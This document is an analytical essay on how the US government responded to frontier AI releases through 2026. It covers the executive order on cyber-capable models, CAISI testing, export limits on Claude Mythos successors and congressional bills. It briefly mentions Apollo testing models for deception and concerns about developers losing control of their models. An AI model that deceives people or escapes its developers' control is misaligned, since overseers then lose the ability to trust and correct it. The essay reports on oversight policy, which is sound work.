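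On 5 May, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the renamed American AI safety institute. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes them as building on earlier partnerships, and reports that CAISI had already completed more than 40 evaluations. Its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, date from August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. When the new administration wanted such an institution, it therefore already had one that was founded in the wave of attention after ChatGPT.

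### The order of 2 June

Trump almost didn't sign the executive order. The White House had invited the heads of leading AI companies to a ceremony on 21 May, but called it off at the last minute. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model, which Trump worried would hold back innovation. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had stepped down as his AI adviser in March, helped persuade him to wait and dropped his opposition once the period was cut to 30 days, according to media reports summarised in the Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). Some people in the industry had wanted 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. Apart from the shorter period, the text barely changed.

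The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to devise a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The director of the NSA uses this test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", which can happen well before public release. Taking part is voluntary, and the order rules out using these provisions to create a compulsory licence. The order also told the Treasury to set up a clearing house with the AI industry and operators of critical infrastructure to find software flaws and coordinate repairs.

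The order refers only to advanced AI capabilities that introduce new national security considerations, and does not mention Mythos or Anthropic. The case for Mythos as a cause rests on the timing and on what people in and around the government told reporters, which are consistent with each other. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* traces the order to Mythos, though it also mentions OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber, a model with similar abilities that followed soon afterwards.

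CSIS nevertheless thought that Mythos had done very little to change the administration's overall approach. Most large developers already let CAISI test their models, so the order mainly extended an existing practice to more agencies. CSIS thought the administration still had little interest in regulation, citing the order's opening, which attributes America's lead in AI partly to its refusal to burden the industry. It considered the order a tentative step in the right direction.

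That is a fair reading of the text, but officials soon went further. On 9 June Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with added safeguards. Three days later the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to make Anthropic suspend access for all foreign nationals. Anthropic could not easily tell who was a foreign national, so it suspended the models for everyone (Forrest, 2026, *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released*). The government had effectively taken a new model off the market ten days after ruling out compulsory licences for new models. By October, Anthropic was again offering a Mythos model, Mythos 5.1, to vetted security professionals.

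The administration has not published the framework it built under the order. Conner (2026) calls it a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*. Altman told Axios that the government had reviewed OpenAI's Astra model before release (*Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*). He said the process was voluntary, "but we of course did it". A company that depends on the government's goodwill may not feel free to refuse. The policy formally requires less than Biden's order, which made developers report their safety tests, but it has probably given officials more influence over when and to whom a company releases a model.

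### What Mythos does to the four explanations

Officials reacted strongly to Mythos even though the public could not use it, so a strong reaction does not require public access. This rules out the strict version of the product-moment explanation, but not a weaker version in which public access is one way for officials to learn of an advance. The NSA and some of the largest companies had Mythos themselves, and their staff could see what it did. Biden had needed someone to show him ChatGPT, and few people in government had anything more than a chart to look at for o3.

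Habituation is also a weak explanation. By April 2026 officials had heard more than three years of AI announcements, yet they reacted more strongly to Mythos than to o1 or o3. Mythos may well have differed in kind from what people were used to, because it found security flaws in the software on their own computers rather than just raising test scores. If so, habituation to rising test scores could still have contributed to the muted reaction to o3, but people can't have become numb to AI in general.

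The election explanation is harder to test because a midterm differs from a presidential election. Trump signed the order 154 days before the midterms, when his own office was not at stake, whereas OpenAI released the o1 preview 54 days before a presidential election. Still, Leicht (2026), in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, had expected little but deadlock in AI policy until the midterms. Congress passed no frontier AI law before the vote, as he expected, but the White House did act. Elections seem to hinder legislation much more than they hinder a president, and most of the American reaction to ChatGPT had also come from the White House.

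The administration changed course under the same president, contrary to the strict coalition explanation. Under that explanation, an administration that had revoked Biden's testing rules and mocked "hand-wringing about safety" would have kept ignoring advances. Its membership had changed slightly, since Sacks had given up his post before Mythos appeared, but he still had enough influence to delay the order.

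The looser explanation, that the administration's existing priorities shaped its response, fits the evidence much better. The administration treated Mythos as a matter of national security, kept the review voluntary and said little about risks other than hacking. These priorities were on record before the model came out. According to PPC Land (2026), Trump had published a national cyber strategy in March, and the testing agreements reflected an AI plan from July 2025. Those priorities don't explain why officials acted in April 2026 and not a year earlier, when the same people were in office and OpenAI had just released o3.

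### A threat with an owner

Mythos probably drew more reaction than o1 and o3 because it demonstrated a threat that particular agencies and companies recognised as their own problem. A software flaw is unusually good evidence of such a threat because outsiders can check that it exists, and someone is responsible for the software and can repair it. OpenBSD's developers could decide they needed a patch without forming an opinion about artificial general intelligence. A bank that runs the affected software is in much the same position, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve were already responsible for keeping banks stable.

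By contrast, even an official who believed the findings about o1 and o3 had nothing specific to act on. OpenAI's "medium" rating for biological risk identified no particular weakness for a laboratory or health department to correct. The American institute had tested o1's hacking on practice challenges, so no company learned from the results that its own product was unsafe. Apollo had tested for deception in invented situations.

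Reactions outside the United States support this account. Within days of the announcement, the Bank of Canada had met the country's major banks to discuss Mythos, and the Bank of England was planning to meet bank and insurance executives. The European Commission spent weeks negotiating for access. These institutions answer to different coalitions from the one in Washington, so Trump's politics cannot explain their concern. People who shared his politics were worried too. A summary of the order by the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) describes models that find unknown flaws, write working attacks and carry out complex operations with minimal human input. Less than two years earlier, Republicans had called Biden's order dangerous.

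The demonstrated threat also helps to explain the policy's narrow scope and the Treasury's leading role, which would otherwise be odd for a department with limited expertise in AI. The classified test measures only hacking, although Mythos was a general-purpose model. If officials had been reacting to rapid progress in general, they would more likely have also covered biological weapons and loss of control, as Biden's order did.

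ChatGPT fits this pattern less well. A senator or president could recognise the threat from cloned voices and fake pictures, and Blumenthal demonstrated one at the hearing, but much of the reaction in 2023 was about systems that did not exist yet. Fear of future models was evidently enough to produce an executive order under a receptive administration, while an unreceptive one seems to have acted only when a threat already existed.

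### Reasons for caution

R1 and Mythos are only two cases, and they differ from each other and from o3 in many ways. R1 was Chinese, free and cheap to train, while Mythos was American, restricted and far more capable, and Anthropic presented it as dangerous from the first day. OpenAI introduced o3 with a video of record scores. If Anthropic had done the same with Mythos, officials might have taken longer to notice. But withholding a model does not by itself alarm governments. In 2019, OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared misuse, and little official action followed.

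The difference in capability is a more serious difficulty. Officials may respond roughly in proportion to danger, and o3 may not have been dangerous enough. The 2024 tests of o1 are consistent with this, since they found it largely on par with earlier models. If so, the muted reaction in 2024 needs no other explanation, and the demonstrated threat was simply a result of greater capability. This may be mostly right about the new administration, but it doesn't explain why governments did far more about ChatGPT, which ran on a much weaker model than o1.

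Public opposition to data centres was also growing in both parties, and Platformer argued that it was putting the administration at odds with its own supporters. This could explain why Trump signed a revised order less than two weeks after calling off the ceremony, instead of dropping it. It does not explain why Bessent and Powell summoned the banks on the first day. The order also does nothing about electricity bills, jobs or local construction, the things people were angry about. CSIS thought that a government responding to the public would have regulated more firmly.

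In the months before Mythos, models were getting steadily better at hacking and the Pentagon testing plan was under way, which may also have contributed to the order. Jones and Baumgartner would expect a government that had ignored a growing problem to act abruptly once it paid attention. If so, Mythos set off a reaction that was already building, and a similar model from another company might have set it off a few months later.

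### Is a policy window open?

OpenAI believes there is now an opening for AI policy. On 9 September 2026, its head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), called on Congress in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* to pass compulsory national safety rules before it adjourned. He wanted independent assessments, incident reports and common measures of how far AI was speeding up AI research. Until Congress acted, OpenAI would support state laws, including some it had previously declined to endorse but reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities.

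A company that will be regulated has an interest in writing the rules early. Lehane wanted the requirements to apply only to a few well-funded laboratories, which would spare small developers. But Axios noted that OpenAI and Anthropic have faced criticism that the regulation they support could make it harder for smaller competitors to keep up. Lehane also said the window was closing, a claim that anyone promoting a proposal has reason to make. Still, OpenAI was asking for obligations that it would have to meet itself, a year and a half after Altman had told senators that requiring prior approval would be disastrous.

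In Kingdon's terms, Lehane was right that the problem was widely recognised and that proposals were ready. A bipartisan group of senators was negotiating a bill, and *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described a draft that would also have overridden state AI laws. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse) connects the renewed interest to recent cyber incidents and to worries about developers losing control of their models. But the political majority was missing. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Trump still opposed regulation. A week after Lehane's article, *Congress' AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) judged the window for action before the midterms "essentially shut".

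Congress had still not passed a comprehensive law on frontier AI by early December 2026, but the proposals before it were much stronger than in 2023. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | Main feature | Support |
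|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Two Democrats and one Republican in the House |
| MONITOR Act | A licence before the release of advanced models | A Democratic senator |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent verification without binding federal safety standards | A Democratic House member |

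The SAFE AI Act goes furthest, but most of it would take effect only 18 months after it became law. Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and Leicht forecast a short window around then, before 2028 presidential candidates begin to campaign on AI. Trump would still have to sign whatever passed, unless Congress had the votes to override his veto.

Meanwhile, the White House has continued with voluntary agreements. In September, six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an accord with the White House, and in early December they accepted deadlines. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that each company must form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, though the auditors have no deadline to finish. Biden's first step, in July 2023, was also to obtain voluntary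 promises from AI companies, including four of these six.

The table sets the four pairs or single releases side by side, with the American reaction in the last column.

| Release | Public access | Visible threat | Election timing | Governing coalition | Reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT with GPT-4 | ChatGPT free; GPT-4 mainly for subscribers | Cloned voices, fake images, false answers, jobs | Just after the 2022 midterms | Biden, with AI companies asking for rules | Hearings, voluntary commitments, an order with compulsory reporting |
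| o1 with o3 | o1 for subscribers; o3 four months after its announcement | Early warnings in OpenAI's safety tests | Just before and after the 2024 presidential election | Biden, then Trump | Government tests of o1; no new federal safety rules; later state laws |
| DeepSeek R1 | Free app with visible reasoning | Data held in China, a Chinese rival, a market fall | Trump's inauguration day | Trump, with priority for the lead over China | Device bans, bills on China, a debate about chip exports |
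| Claude Mythos Preview | Selected organisations only | Flaws in widely used software | Seven months before the 2026 midterms | Trump, after Sacks had left his post | Bank meeting, testing agreements, voluntary review, limits on foreign access to its successors |
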